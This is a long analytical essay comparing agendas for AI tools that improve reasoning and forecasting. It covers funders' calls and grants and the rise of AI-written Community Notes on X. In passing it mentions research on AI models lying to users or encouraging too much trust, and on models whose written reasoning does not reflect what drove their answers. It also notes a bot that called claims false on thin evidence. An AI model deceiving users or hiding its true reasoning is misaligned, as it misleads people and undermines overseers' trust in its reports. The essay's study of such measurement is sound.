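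Lewis is one winner describing his own product, but he describes specific changes. About 200 people had joined the competition's online forum, and some stayed and kept improving their projects. He has since let subscribers, who pay $10 a year, publish a whole tree of arguments with one click. Other people who rate its statements get a linked copy they can change.

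## What the lists share, where they differ, and how each expects to help

HowTruthful shows the arguments for and against a statement, and most of the other agendas propose something similar. This overlap could help a builder or funder choose a project, but the reasons for it matter. Some writers want the same tool for different reasons, and many got their ideas from one another.

### Three shorter lists

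In *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, Benjamin Todd (2024), a co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, encourages people to start companies or nonprofits that use AI to improve forecasting and decisions. He suggests beginning with ordinary customers, perhaps in finance, to gain money and credibility. The founders could then give political leaders a free version, so that leaders would already be using the tool for other things if they suddenly had to make a huge decision about AI. Todd calls the post an invitation to explore, not a worked-out proposal.

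Finance is an awkward place to start because hedge funds pay for forecasts that their rivals don't have, mostly about prices and over periods short enough to trade on. A company that serves them well may learn little about treaties. Relatedly, Todd mentions that staying independent and trustworthy may conflict with making money and getting access to AI companies' best models.

Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, listed nine ideas, several of them for testing or organising forecasts. One is to check whether an AI forecaster's predictions contradict each other. Suppose it gives a bill a 40% chance of passing by June and a 35% chance of passing by December. Any bill that passes by June has also passed by December, so the December figure should be at least as high. Researchers can catch this mistake without waiting for the vote. But a forecaster that answers 40%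 and 45% passes the test even if the bill has no chance.

Gooen also suggests giving AI agents access to AI companies' private chat logs to measure how often models lied to users or encouraged too much trust. This would show how models behave with real people, which tests with invented conversations can't fully do. It would require the companies' cooperation or a legal power to make them share the logs.

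Convergent Research, which sets up nonprofit teams to build things that scientific fields lack, released its Gap Map in April 2025 (*A mission control for frontier technology*). The map covers 20 fields and draws on hundreds of conversations with scientists and others (*About*). One entry, *Limited Tools for Improving Individual, Social and Societal Epistemics*, responds to misinformation and to algorithms that favour engagement, and does not mention AI takeover. It proposes extending Community Notes, letting users build their own feeds, protecting people from scams, and verifying people's identities without exposing their private data.

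### Which tools appear on which lists

In the table, ● means an agenda has an entry or project for that kind of tool, and ○ means a brief mention or a partial match. AOI is the AI Objectives Institute and CIP is the Collective Intelligence Project. The Forethought column combines the March 2025 paper with the design sketches, and the FLF column combines the hackathon list, the fellowship and the epistemic stack.

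| Kind of tool | Ought | AOI | CIP | Finnveden | Forethought | FLF | Coefficient Giving | Todd | Gooen | Gap Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | | ○ | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| Fact-checking and notes | | | | ○ | ● | ● | | | ○ | ● |
| Provenance | ○ | ● | | ○ | ● | ● | | | ○ | ○ |
| Track records of sources | | | | | ● | ○ | | | ○ | ○ |
| Evaluation of AI honesty | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | | ○ | ● | |
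| Argument and reflection aids | ● | ● | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| Negotiation and facilitation | | ○ | ○ | | ● | ● | | | | ● |
| Public input | | ● | ● | | ○ | ○ | | | | ○ |
| AI advice inside government | | ○ | | ● | ○ | | | ○ | | |
| Limits on persuasion | | | | ● | ○ | | | | | ○ |

Some of these marks are matters of judgement. For example, Coefficient Giving's call lists two broad areas, forecasting and sound reasoning, and the second could cover several rows.

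Argument and reflection aids appear on eight of the ten lists, more than any other kind of tool, but the category is very broad. It includes Ought's research assistant, the AI Objectives Institute's journaling tool and Todd's "decision coach", which have little in common except that they help someone think.

Forecasting is a more specific point of agreement. Six lists, all written mainly for people who worry about advanced AI, have an entry for it. The Gap Map entry doesn't include it, but that is weak evidence against forecasting because the entry is about misinformation.

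Five lists include tests of whether AI models are honest, or six if *Truthful AI* is counted. When a reader asked whether people would trust AI models not to be subtly biased, the reply on Forethought's newsletter was that such tests, called "epistemic virtue evals", could be a foundation for some of the other designs.

Only Finnveden proposes a government agency for AI advice or detailed laws against AI persuasion, and only Forethought has a full design for rating public figures. It makes sense that few lists propose laws, because most are written for people who build software, and a small team can start on a browser extension without new legislation.

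Only the Gap Map has an entry for verifying identity while protecting privacy. The omission from the other lists is harder to explain, because bridging algorithms, public votes on Polis and the reputation system in the epistemic stack all work badly if one person can pose as many people. Goldhaber and Oly Sourbut mention proof of personhood in a footnote to their essay on the stack.

### What no list contains

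Nearly all these tools either process information that is already recorded or collect people's opinions. None of the lists includes paying a reporter to attend council meetings or a statistical office to run a new survey. Gooen's proposed information hub comes closest, since it would pay contributors according to how useful their information is.

This omission matters because better analysis can't replace a missing observation. In the dispute over COVID-19's origin, an epistemic stack could show that the answer depends on how investigators searched for early cases, but it couldn't find patients whom nobody tested. As AI makes documents easier to analyse, a lack of new facts is likely to hold people back more often.

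The lists also lack a trial of whether a tool improves real decisions. Finnveden proposes related experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth, but they would mostly use test questions. A trial could, for instance, give a forecasting tool to 30 of 60 local councils and compare how far building projects in the two groups ran over budget two years later. Councils make many similar decisions with recorded outcomes, so they are much easier to study than a foreign ministry. The result might not carry over to a nuclear crisis, but a tool that can't help a council estimate the cost of a school probably won't help with harder decisions.

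### Five theories of change

The agendas rely on five theories of change, often more than one at a time, and a project's team needs to know which it is pursuing before it can measure progress. For example, if twelve officials in a foreign ministry used an AI forecaster every week and nobody outside the ministry had heard of it, the project would succeed if its goal was to improve a few important decisions, but not if its goal was to make public figures lie less or to give the public a say.

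Todd relies more directly than the others on **better decisions by a few key actors**, and Finnveden also gives such decisions a lot of weight. In the August essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects AI companies and governments to matter most when transformative AI first appears. He wants some forecasting projects to start inside AI companies, so that they continue even if outsiders' tools can no longer compete. He expects working with governments to involve more friction and would weakly prefer to improve the tools elsewhere first.

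The step most likely to fail is getting leaders to consult the tool when it matters. If the tool raises the chance of a good decision from 60% to 75%, but leaders use it for only one major decision in five, the average chance across all major decisions rises only to 63%. It would count against the theory if officials used a tool for hundreds of routine questions and then ignored it in a crisis, or opened it only to justify what they had already decided.

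Forethought expects its collective epistemics tools, including the tests of AI models, to help by creating incentives for honesty. *Truthful AI* would create a similar incentive through penalties. The main weakness of this approach is that exposing a falsehood achieves little if voters or customers don't mind.

Researchers could test part of this theory on X by comparing users whose posts narrowly received a note with users whose posts narrowly missed one because the note scored just below the threshold for appearing. The two groups should otherwise be fairly similar, so the comparison resembles an experiment. If the users who received a note went on to post as many misleading claims as those who didn't, that would be evidence against the theory. It wouldn't be decisive, because one note is a much milder penalty than a bad rating that appears wherever someone posts online.

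Finnveden's indirect strategy is to use **demonstrations to attract investment**. His 2026 article with Cotton-Barratt for Forethought also relies on this strategy in its advice to win over well-funded organisations. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had also suggested that showing an application's value could change what the market pays for.

This is the weakest step in the theory, because an impressed official may still spend the money on something else. It would count against the theory if, a year after seeing an excellent demonstration, organisations had assigned no more staff or computing power to such tools than similar organisations that hadn't seen it. Finnveden also hopes that a demonstration would alert people to how much better informed AI companies could soon be than everyone else, and lead them to demand more transparency, so spending isn't the only effect to measure.

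The Collective Intelligence Project relies on legitimacy through participation, and so does the AI Objectives Institute to a large extent. The main weakness is that the organisation receiving the public's answer can usually ignore it. To check whether this happens, the organisation could write down its intended policy and seal it before the public assembly begins. If the final policies almost always match the sealed ones, the assemblies aren't changing decisions.

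Legitimacy also requires people to accept decisions they dislike. Researchers could compare people who disagreed with a decision made after an assembly with people who disagreed with a similar decision made without one. If the first group were just as likely to call the decision unfair, participation wouldn't be providing the legitimacy its supporters want.

**Help with AI safety research.** Ought began with this aim, and Forethought's 2025 paper includes automated safety research among its tools. Finnveden's work on scalable oversight also fits this category. The main weakness of this approach is that a tool that helps people check AI safety research may help just as much with making AI more capable. Todd would therefore be more comfortable with methods for telling whether existing models are being truthful than with new models designed for forecasting.

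This theory is the easiest to test quickly. Researchers can plant errors in AI-written safety papers and see whether reviewers who have the tool find more of them. If the tool is equally good at finding errors in AI capabilities research, it may still be useful, but it gives safety research no obvious advantage.

### How independent the lists are

Several people connect lists that look separate in the table.

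| Person | Connections |
|---|---|
| Carl Shulman | suggested Todd's idea, and supplied many of the ideas in both of Finnveden's lists |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | co-wrote *Truthful AI*, the hackathon list, and Forethought's 2025 paper and sketches |
| Oly Sourbut | co-wrote Forethought's sketches and the essay on the epistemic stack |
| Lukas Finnveden | wrote two lists, advised on Coefficient Giving's call, and co-wrote a 2026 article with Cotton-Barratt |
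| Andreas Stuhlmüller | co-founded Elicit, helped start the 2025 hackathon, and advised on Forethought's paper and sketches |
| Eric Drexler | advised on Forethought's 2025 paper and contributed to the Gap Map |

Todd and Finnveden reached similar conclusions in 2024, but perhaps not independently, since both credit Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI. His influence is the easiest to overlook because he didn't write any of the lists.

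Forethought's author page *Owen Cotton-Barratt* lists Sourbut, a Future of Life Foundation staff member, as a co-author of every instalment of the design sketches. Forethought and the foundation both want readers to be able to trace a claim back to its origins, but their agreement on provenance tracing partly reflects one person's views.

The foundation supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the 2025 paper, and Forethought states in *Donate* that this research informed the foundation's fellowship call.

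In the sketches, Forethought thanks people associated with five of the other nine columns: Stuhlmüller, Finnveden, Goldhaber, Gooen and Deger Turan, who used to run the AI Objectives Institute. It also thanks Owain Evans, of *Truthful AI*. Some of these people may have argued against particular designs, but they had probably heard most of the same arguments before they wrote their own lists.

A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If *n* equally good judgements have errors with a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their average is as reliable as this many independent judgements:

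*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Nobody has measured *r* for these lists. If it were 0.6, the six lists that include forecasting would count as 1.5 independent ones. Six more from the same circle would raise that only to about 1.6, while one independent list would raise it to 2.5. Asking people outside the circle, such as civil servants who have to act on forecasts, is therefore a better way to find out whether forecasting deserves its place.

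In a small field, the people who have thought most about a subject usually know one another, and their criticism may have improved the lists, so the overlap doesn't show that the ideas are bad.

The Gap Map is the best available check on the other lists because its sources are mostly different from theirs. Convergent Research's *Improved Observatory of the Information Environment*, which covers one of the Gap Map's proposed capabilities, points to the Carnegie Endowment, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the company Blackbird.AI, among others. The Gap Map, Forethought and the hackathon organisers all want to extend Community Notes, but their agreement isn't independent because all three had already seen it succeed on X. Its record there is better evidence for the idea than the number of groups proposing to extend it.

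The choice of columns also affects which tools seem popular. *For researchers* presents a separate map of the "democratic capabilities" that societies need as AI develops, intended for political scientists and democratic theorists as well as machine-learning researchers. A table built from lists like that one would probably have public input near the top and forecasting much lower.

Groups with different politics can also want similar tools. FIRE (2025), an American free-speech organisation, announced $1 million in grants with the Cosmos Institute for open-source "truth-seeking AI". It said it aimed to build freedom into AI rather than censorship or control. FIRE might welcome a tool that helps people examine arguments, but it would probably be much warier of Finnveden's laws on persuasion or an official body that judges what AI systems may state.

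## What funders asked for and what they paid for

Coefficient Giving called for proposals on AI for forecasting and AI for sound reasoning, and planned to spend about $8 million to $10 million on those it received by 6 February 2026. It expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years, which implies between 8 and 100 grants. The call also served as an agenda, because it described projects that Coefficient Giving hoped someone would propose.

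### The projects Coefficient Giving had in mind

| Area | Example | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | AI forecaster | give probabilities for questions like those on public forecasting sites |
| Forecasting | model builder | turn a written explanation into a program that calculates a forecast |
| Forecasting | question writer | supply new questions for training and testing forecasters |
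| Forecasting | question splitter | break "What will be the overall effect of X?" into things people can measure |
| Forecasting | rationale writer | explain a forecast in terms that suit a particular decision-maker |
| Sound reasoning | fact-tracer | follow a claim's sources back to the first one |
| Sound reasoning | argument analyser | separate premises from conclusions and look for errors |
| Sound reasoning | arbitrator | read a debate and suggest bets the two sides could make |
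| Sound reasoning | tests of AI models | measure truthfulness, consistency and awareness of their own limits |

The forecasting half covered questions that need judgement because there is too little data for a statistical model, such as the risk of nuclear war. Coefficient Giving wanted forecasts that were relevant as well as accurate. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most people have no reason to do anything differently. A forecast of emissions under a carbon tax is more useful because it helps people decide whether to have the tax.

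One suggested test would check whether a model can explain its own answers. The tester asks the model to justify an answer, changes the factor it cites, and sees whether the answer changes. Suppose a model cites an applicant's debts as its reason for refusing a loan. If it still refuses after the tester removes the debts, its explanation was at best incomplete. Coefficient Giving hoped that publishing such results would make AI companies compete to improve their results.

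Coefficient Giving judged proposals on how likely they were to succeed and how much they could improve high-stakes decisions if they did. Companies and individuals had to meet a higher standard than nonprofits. Applicants didn't need a background in catastrophic risk, because Coefficient Giving expected better forecasting and reasoning to be useful across subjects. It was less sure what it wanted from projects on sound reasoning than from those on forecasting, and it expected to fund more of the forecasting projects.

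Besides pointing to the small sums involved, Coefficient Giving answered the worry about speeding up AI by saying that the money would go to particular uses of AI, not to better underlying models. It added that work on calibration and transparency should make AI safer, and it tried to define the call's scope to avoid rewarding abilities that help AI act on its own or deceive people. This is a good answer for a fact-tracer but a weaker one for question writing, which is meant to produce training data. A programme too small to speed up AI may also be too small to improve many decisions, though it could still do more good than harm if it paid for uses that AI companies neglect.

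The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal* is one of the few funding applications that are public. The Unjournal pays experts to review research in economics and policy, and it proposed using their reviews to test how well AI judges papers. In a pilot with 55 papers, the AI's ratings correlated with the experts' at roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The experts placed a paper on forest regrowth at the 50th percentile, while the AI placed it at the 87th. A model that compared the two sets of criticisms matched 88% of the experts' points on that paper to the AI's, but the AI seems to have missed one of the most important.

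The Unjournal accepts that expert reviews aren't ground truth. A moderate correlation between the AI's judgments and the experts' could mean that the AI judges badly or that experts disagree with one another, so the most useful comparison is with the correlation between two experts. The Unjournal asked for between $40,000 and $700,000, and it is unclear whether Coefficient Giving paid any of it.

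### A smaller round and a closed fund

On 25 February, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals but expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as the one for transformative AI.

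Neither announcement gives a reason. A shortage of money is unlikely, since Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published between those two dates, reports more than $1 billion of giving in 2025 and higher budgets for nearly every fund. The letter also describes grantmakers' time as scarce. Moving forecasting grants into larger funds may have been meant to save staff time, but this is a guess. The funder still had some interest in the subject. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a University of Washington funding notice dated 19 March, lists AI for epistemics and forecasting among the topics for which the funder would still support courses and events.

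Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published a list of grants from the call. In 2026 it announced the results of a different call, on helping people into high-impact careers, which awarded about $13 million to 28 organisations. Its updates from the same period include no similar announcement for forecasting and sound reasoning.

People in the field were divided over whether forecasting deserved a fund. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a former top-ranked user of the prediction site Manifold, argues that nearly $100 million of grants had not demonstrably improved any decisions. The post compares forecasting to cryptocurrency, as a solution in search of a problem. Its author was happy to see the fund close, but expected Coefficient Giving to keep spending at least $5 million a year on forecasting. One commenter thought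 the remaining grants might become more useful, because they would presumably have to meet the same standards as other grants in their new funds.

The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received tens of millions of dollars, replied that its research had informed some very important decisions but that many of the details were confidential. The institute shows its case studies to funders and lets them judge. Its head also argued that it should be compared with think tanks, whose benefits are similarly hard to trace. Another reader objected, rightly it seems, that informing a decision isn't enough without evidence that the decision improved. Confidentiality may be unavoidable when the clients are governments, but it prevents outsiders from checking the field's impact, even though the field asks everyone else to keep public scores.

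### Small grants for open inquiry

The Cosmos Institute, which supports people who combine philosophy with building technology, gives much smaller grants. Its *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* introduces 24 builders, most of them in a programme run with the free-speech organisation FIRE. Winners each received $1,000 to $10,000 and had 90 days to build a prototype. If all 24 had received the maximum, the total would have been $240,000, about a quarter of the largest grant that Coefficient Giving considered typical.

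Cosmos Institute's largest group so far has 80 projects, 33 of them in the truth-seeking track with FIRE. The institute describes each project in a single line, so any sorting is rough. About a third of the 33 test or monitor AI models, and only one or two concern forecasting. The others include a browser extension that shows competing evidence, a tool that maps whether a claim has more than one source, and an assistant for legislators that cites public records.

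Coefficient Giving wanted to prevent catastrophic mistakes by powerful people, whereas Cosmos Institute wants to protect open argument and people's ability to think for themselves. If an official acts on a machine's accurate probability without further thought, the tool has done what Coefficient Giving hoped for, but Cosmos Institute might consider that a partial failure. A separate track of 40 projects on human autonomy includes several tools designed to withhold or delay answers. One sends a user's question to friends instead of answering it, and another is a lab notebook that makes scientists record their own judgement before it offers an interpretation.

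One earlier grantee, a team at Oxford, built a chatbot for moral disagreements so charged that people avoid discussing them. Cosmos Institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more* describes how users state their view, choose how disagreeable the chatbot should be, and argue with it for ten minutes. The team also discussed the chatbot with 16 experts at a seminar and found that even the experts instinctively tried to win instead of reflecting. That is a useful result for a few thousand dollars, because it suggests that changing the kind of conversation would help more than using a more capable model.

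### Matching the money to the tools

Most of the larger sums went to forecasting, and they came before the call. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2026), which copies the funder's records, lists $5.5 million for the forecasting site Metaculus in May 2022. Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation* lists $356,000 in May 2025 for research on writing forecasting questions automatically. Outside this group of funders, Packard Foundation's *The Change Org Charitable Foundation* records $250,000 in 2026 for an AI tool that would give policymakers a fuller picture of public opinion from citizens' assemblies.

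The table uses the same kinds of tool as the comparison of the agendas. The last column is a judgement about likely buyers.

| Kind of tool | Disclosed money | Could it be sold without grants? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | $5.5 million for Metaculus and $356,000 for FutureSearch | yes, to traders and companies |
| Argument and reflection aids | $31 million from Elicit's investors, and small Cosmos Institute grants | yes for research assistants, less clearly for reflection |
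| Public input | $250,000 from the Packard Foundation, and $500,000 to the AI Objectives Institute, partly for a journaling tool | sometimes, to governments |
| Provenance | just over $200,000 from the Future of Life Foundation's competition, and small Cosmos grants | few obvious buyers |
| Evaluation of AI honesty | small Cosmos grants | perhaps, to AI companies |
| Fact-checking and notes | small Cosmos grants | perhaps, to platforms |
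| Negotiation and facilitation | small Cosmos grants | yes, for commercial disputes |
| AI advice inside government | a small Cosmos grant | yes, if governments want it |
| Track records of sources | a small Cosmos grant for academic research, none found for public figures | perhaps, to traders |
| Limits on persuasion | small Cosmos grants to measure it, none found for drafting laws | no |

Public data on grants are too incomplete for exact totals. Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* covers a $121,124 contract that has a page on the funder's site, but notes that the funder typically published no pages for contract work. Some donations also follow private recommendations. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) says that Coefficient Giving and Longview, another adviser to donors, were recommending Forethought to people in their networks, and the resulting gifts may not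 appear in either organisation's records. The Cosmos Institute doesn't give the amount of each grant. Rejected applications are nearly always private, so an almost empty row could mean that funders turned such projects down or that nobody proposed any.

### Why forecasting attracted the money

Researchers can score forecasts, so progress is easy to show to funders and customers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and names three startups behind them: FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), one founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Founders with spectacular results have the most reason to talk about them, so the result is weak evidence of typical returns, but it is the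 sort of story that attracts investors. Forethought had already judged that some investors would probably want to fund forecasting tools.

Forecasting attracted grants partly because its results can be measured, which also helps explain why it needed them less over time. Coefficient Giving had thought general models might match the best human forecasters before 2030, even without special training. By November 2026, Alexander expected them to reach that level by the end of the year. A grant that only made forecasts of ordinary events slightly more accurate would have paid for an improvement the market was about to supply.

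The forecasts that would help most with policy are less well tested. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander notes that all three startups offer conditional forecasts anyway. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. For example, countries that adopt a carbon tax may be those already cutting emissions, so low emissions after a tax don't show the tax caused them. Nobody can rerun a country without the tax, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one change. Traders can often make money without knowing what causes what, so this research probably depends more on grants.

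Companies neglect laws on persuasion because there is no buyer, but that doesn't explain why charities would, since they exist largely to pay for things without buyers. Advocacy groups and legislatures normally pay to draft laws, and that money wouldn't show up among grants for AI tools. When the forecasting programme began in 2024, a commenter on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* favoured pushing forecasting groups to earn revenue as a sign that they provide real value. Revenue is a fair test of a tool for traders, but it would be a poor test of one meant to help voters, who benefit from better public debate whether or not they pay.

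Project size seems to affect which tools continue more than which ones get started. Giovanni Occhipinti, another Cosmos grantee, built software that detects when a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect what drove its answer. It was right more than 90% of the time, yet Cosmos Institute reported that he was still looking for funders to continue the work. Finding continued funding would be harder for a shared database of sources, which needs upkeep for as long as people rely on it. A prize pays once, and a typical grant under the call would have ended within two years.

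Legal risk could explain why none of the funded projects rates public figures. The nearest one, Replication Radar, looks for warning signs across whole academic fields, such as small samples and groups of authors who mostly cite each other. Its maker found that it could pick out most of the papers in psychology's replication crisis using only earlier data, but that means little unless we know how many sound papers it also flagged. Researchers are probably less likely to sue over such a warning than a politician is over a bad rating. But only Forethought has published a full design for rating public figures, so there may just have been few applicants.

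Doubts about impact explain the closure of the Forecasting Fund at least as well as any other explanation, though Coefficient Giving hasn't confirmed that they were the reason. An entrepreneur whose companies had provided forecasting software to more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks since 2006 said in the forum debate that clients had cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers ignored forecasts that didn't suit them, never because the predictions were inaccurate. The entrepreneur wanted funders to pay for ways of getting leaders to agree in advance how a forecast would change their decision.

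A supplier has an obvious reason to blame its customers, but this account does point to a weakness in Coefficient Giving's call for applications. Coefficient Giving said it would have more confidence in applicants who had worked with high-stakes decision-makers or could show that such people wanted the tool, but this was one of two criteria it singled out as not essential.

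## Which proposed tools were built and used, 2022 to 2026

By late 2026, somebody had built at least a prototype of nearly every kind of tool on the lists. But several of the most widely used ones came from companies that would have thought of them without the published agendas, so how widely a tool is used should be rated separately from how much credit the agendas deserve for it.

Uptake is the furthest point that any version of an idea has reached:

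- No known attempt.
- Prototype: somebody has built it for research or as a demonstration.
- Maintained product: somebody keeps it running and outsiders can use it.
- Major use: a large platform, company or public body uses it in its normal work.

How much credit an agenda gets for a tool depends on whether the tool's builders cite the agenda, share people or funding with it, or came to the idea independently. A shared funder is weaker evidence of influence than a citation, because builders can accept funding for an idea they already had. Neither scale measures whether a tool works well. The last column of the table is a judgement.

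| Proposed tool | Furthest version | Uptake | Credit | As soon without the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | Elicit | maintained product | Ought built it | similar tools, probably |
| Summaries of public opinion | Talk to the City in Tokyo | major use | its makers wrote the agenda | perhaps a little later |
| Public input into a model's principles | one principle in Claude 3 | major use | shared people | probably not |
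| Tests written by communities | Weval | maintained product | its makers wrote the agenda | probably not in this form |
| AI-written notes on X | X's own note writer | major use | independent, with shared money behind one early bot | yes |
| Notes on any website | a browser extension | prototype | independent | yes |
| AI forecasters | products from three startups | maintained product | partly shared money | yes, or nearly |
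| AI mediation | the Habermas Machine | prototype | independent | yes |
| Citation and claim checking | Grok's replies on X | major use | independent | yes |
| Shared records of claims | entries to the epistemic stack competition | prototype | builders cite the agenda | no |
| Track records of sources | early prototypes | prototype | unclear | unclear |
| Negotiation software | a purchasing bot at Walmart | major use | independent | yes, it came first |
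| AI advice agency in government | none | no known attempt | none | not applicable |
| Law on AI persuasion | rules in California and the EU that cover part of the problem | in force | independent | yes, they came first |

A tool is easiest to credit to an agenda when the same people wrote the agenda and built the tool. Among the ideas left for others to build, the shared record of claims has the best-documented link between proposal and tools, because entrants built to the Future of Life Foundation's specification. However, the foundation also offered prizes, which may have been part of why they built them.

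### How AI came to write notes for X

*More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025) describes a study of Community Notes before AI writers were added. Most unpublished notes lack enough ratings from volunteers, so adding AI writers could have made the problem worse by giving the same volunteers more to read.

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in mid-2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the program at X's parent company, SpaceXAI, explain how it works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

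1. A developer registers a bot, which writes 50 trial notes. Software checks that at least 95% have working links, that at least 98% aren't abusive, and that enough of them resemble notes volunteers have liked.
2. The bot receives posts that users want checked. Some users ask for a note directly, and others reply to a post by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true. In June 2026 the smallest feed averaged 428 posts a day and the largest more than 24,000.
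3. The bot researches a post and proposes a note, which X labels as AI-written for the volunteers.
4. Volunteers rate the note, and the same bridging algorithm that judges human notes decides whether it appears.

A quota protects the volunteers' time. It depends on the bot's hit rate:

(notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes counted

The number of notes a bot can submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by its total. A bot with 12 helpful notes and 2 unhelpful ones out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and can submit 50 notes a day. A bot with 22 helpful and 2 unhelpful out of 100 has a hit rate of 20% and can submit 500. Among human notes that attract enough ratings, 10.4% end up helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, a hit rate of 1.4%. A bot with the same hit rate could submit about five notes a day.

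The quota has a drawback, which is that it rewards bots for avoiding subjects on which volunteers disagree, however misleading the post.

### The first approved note and the foundation's part in it

X didn't get the idea from the agendas. In the interview by Baxter and colleagues, Keith Coleman dates Community Notes to the end of 2019, when the company was looking for something faster and more trusted than professional fact-checkers. In June 2025, six months before Forethought published its sketch, *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes*, by X staff and academics, discussed bringing language models into the system. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September.

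Nathan Young's bot wrote the first AI-written Community Note that volunteers approved. *World's First AI Community Note*, which he published as nathanpmyoung, describes how the bot worked. Perplexity, a research model, searched the web and summarised what it found. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted a note, and another call to the same model opened the cited page to check that it supported the note, because language models often invent web addresses. Filters then removed notes that were about jokes, made only minor corrections, or claimed that something hadn't happened.

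The last filter dealt with the bot's persistent tendency to call claims false on the basis of a few search results. When rumours spread that Donald Trump had died, for example, Young instructed it to write only that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August 2025, according to Reuters. People saw the bot's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks.

Young thanks the investor Jaan Tallinn and, separately, the Future of Life Foundation for funding, and doubts that he and his lead developer would have done the work without it. The dates would fit the foundation's *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which ran from 14 July to 3 October 2025, but Young doesn't mention a fellowship. His post shows only that the foundation helped pay for the bot.

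The money probably affected whose bot came first more than when AI notes arrived, since X had already built the interface and other developers were using it. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* counted eight AI writers within about 80 days of X enabling them. The busiest, which X's software had named "zesty walnut grackle", had written 1,143 notes, of which 174 (15%) were rated helpful. The leading human had written 443, of which 105 (24%) were rated helpful.

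### From a tenth of visible notes to half

| Period | AI share of the notes that readers see | Source |
|---|---|---|
| early November 2025 | 5% to 10%, from eight accounts | CJR |
| December 2025 | about 11% | Indicator |
| early January 2026 | about 18% | Indicator |
| first three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3%, from eight accounts | Indicator |
| June 2026 | 52%, from X's own writer alone | Miller and colleagues |

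The November figure comes from CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), and the winter figures from Indicator's *Grok, is this true*. The daily tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* shows a peak of almost 59% on 5 May, which includes notes that AI and people wrote together.

Control over AI-written Community Notes is concentrated, mostly in X itself. The company runs a bot called the Community Writer, and DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X operates all six of the dominant AI writers. In May, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* had warned instead that power over fact-checking was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers.

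The Community Writer predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, drafts several notes with two versions of Grok, and discards those that volunteers probably won't like. Once a note has at least three ratings, it deletes the note if approval looks unlikely. In June 2026 it proposed 41% of all notes but used only 22% of volunteers' ratings. Forethought's design for notes on every website would also have to predict approval, because it would show notes before anybody has rated them. X uses its predictions only to hold notes back, which is safer because people still approve every note that readers see.

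Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes reaching readers each day rose by 86%. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and in June, 42% of the posts with a visible note had only AI notes. But the figures also imply that human notes declined somewhat. If the Community Writer wrote 52% of the notes in September, as it did in June, everyone else wrote 48% of a total 1.86 times as large, or about 11% fewer notes than before AI arrived. Other bots wrote some of those, so the drop in human notes would be larger.

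AI notes may not have caused the drop. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* shows that the number of active human authors was already mostly falling in 2025. Only 29% of those who started in early 2023 were still writing two years later.

### Speed, helpfulness and bias

Speed matters because a note can't help people who have already read and shared the post. In June 2026, when the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. The previous winter, bots were often slower than people. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a bot for three months, and two-thirds of the human notes on the same posts came before the bot's. Their bot had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. X's largest feed now includes some posts within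 nine minutes of publication, though half the posts in it are more than three hours old when they arrive.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found almost no difference in speed, with a median of 6.0 hours to a verdict for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones. But it measured from when each note was proposed, so the comparison doesn't show whether AI notes reach readers sooner because they are written sooner.

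On helpfulness, two studies seem to contradict each other.

| Study | Notes compared | AI notes that readers saw | Human notes that readers saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | all notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | notes on the posts their bot covered, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the contradiction. Human notes on the posts that Li and Bakker's bot covered succeeded about twice as often as human notes in general. Bots receive posts that many users want checked, and any decent note on such a post is more likely to succeed. Part of the higher success rate that R Street Institute credits to AI comes from working on these easier posts.

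Li and Bakker point out that their bot's late notes also collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. To correct for this, they counted only ratings from volunteers who had rated every note on a post. By that measure, the AI notes scored slightly higher. The difference in how many would have appeared, 2.4% against 1.9%, was too small to rule out chance.

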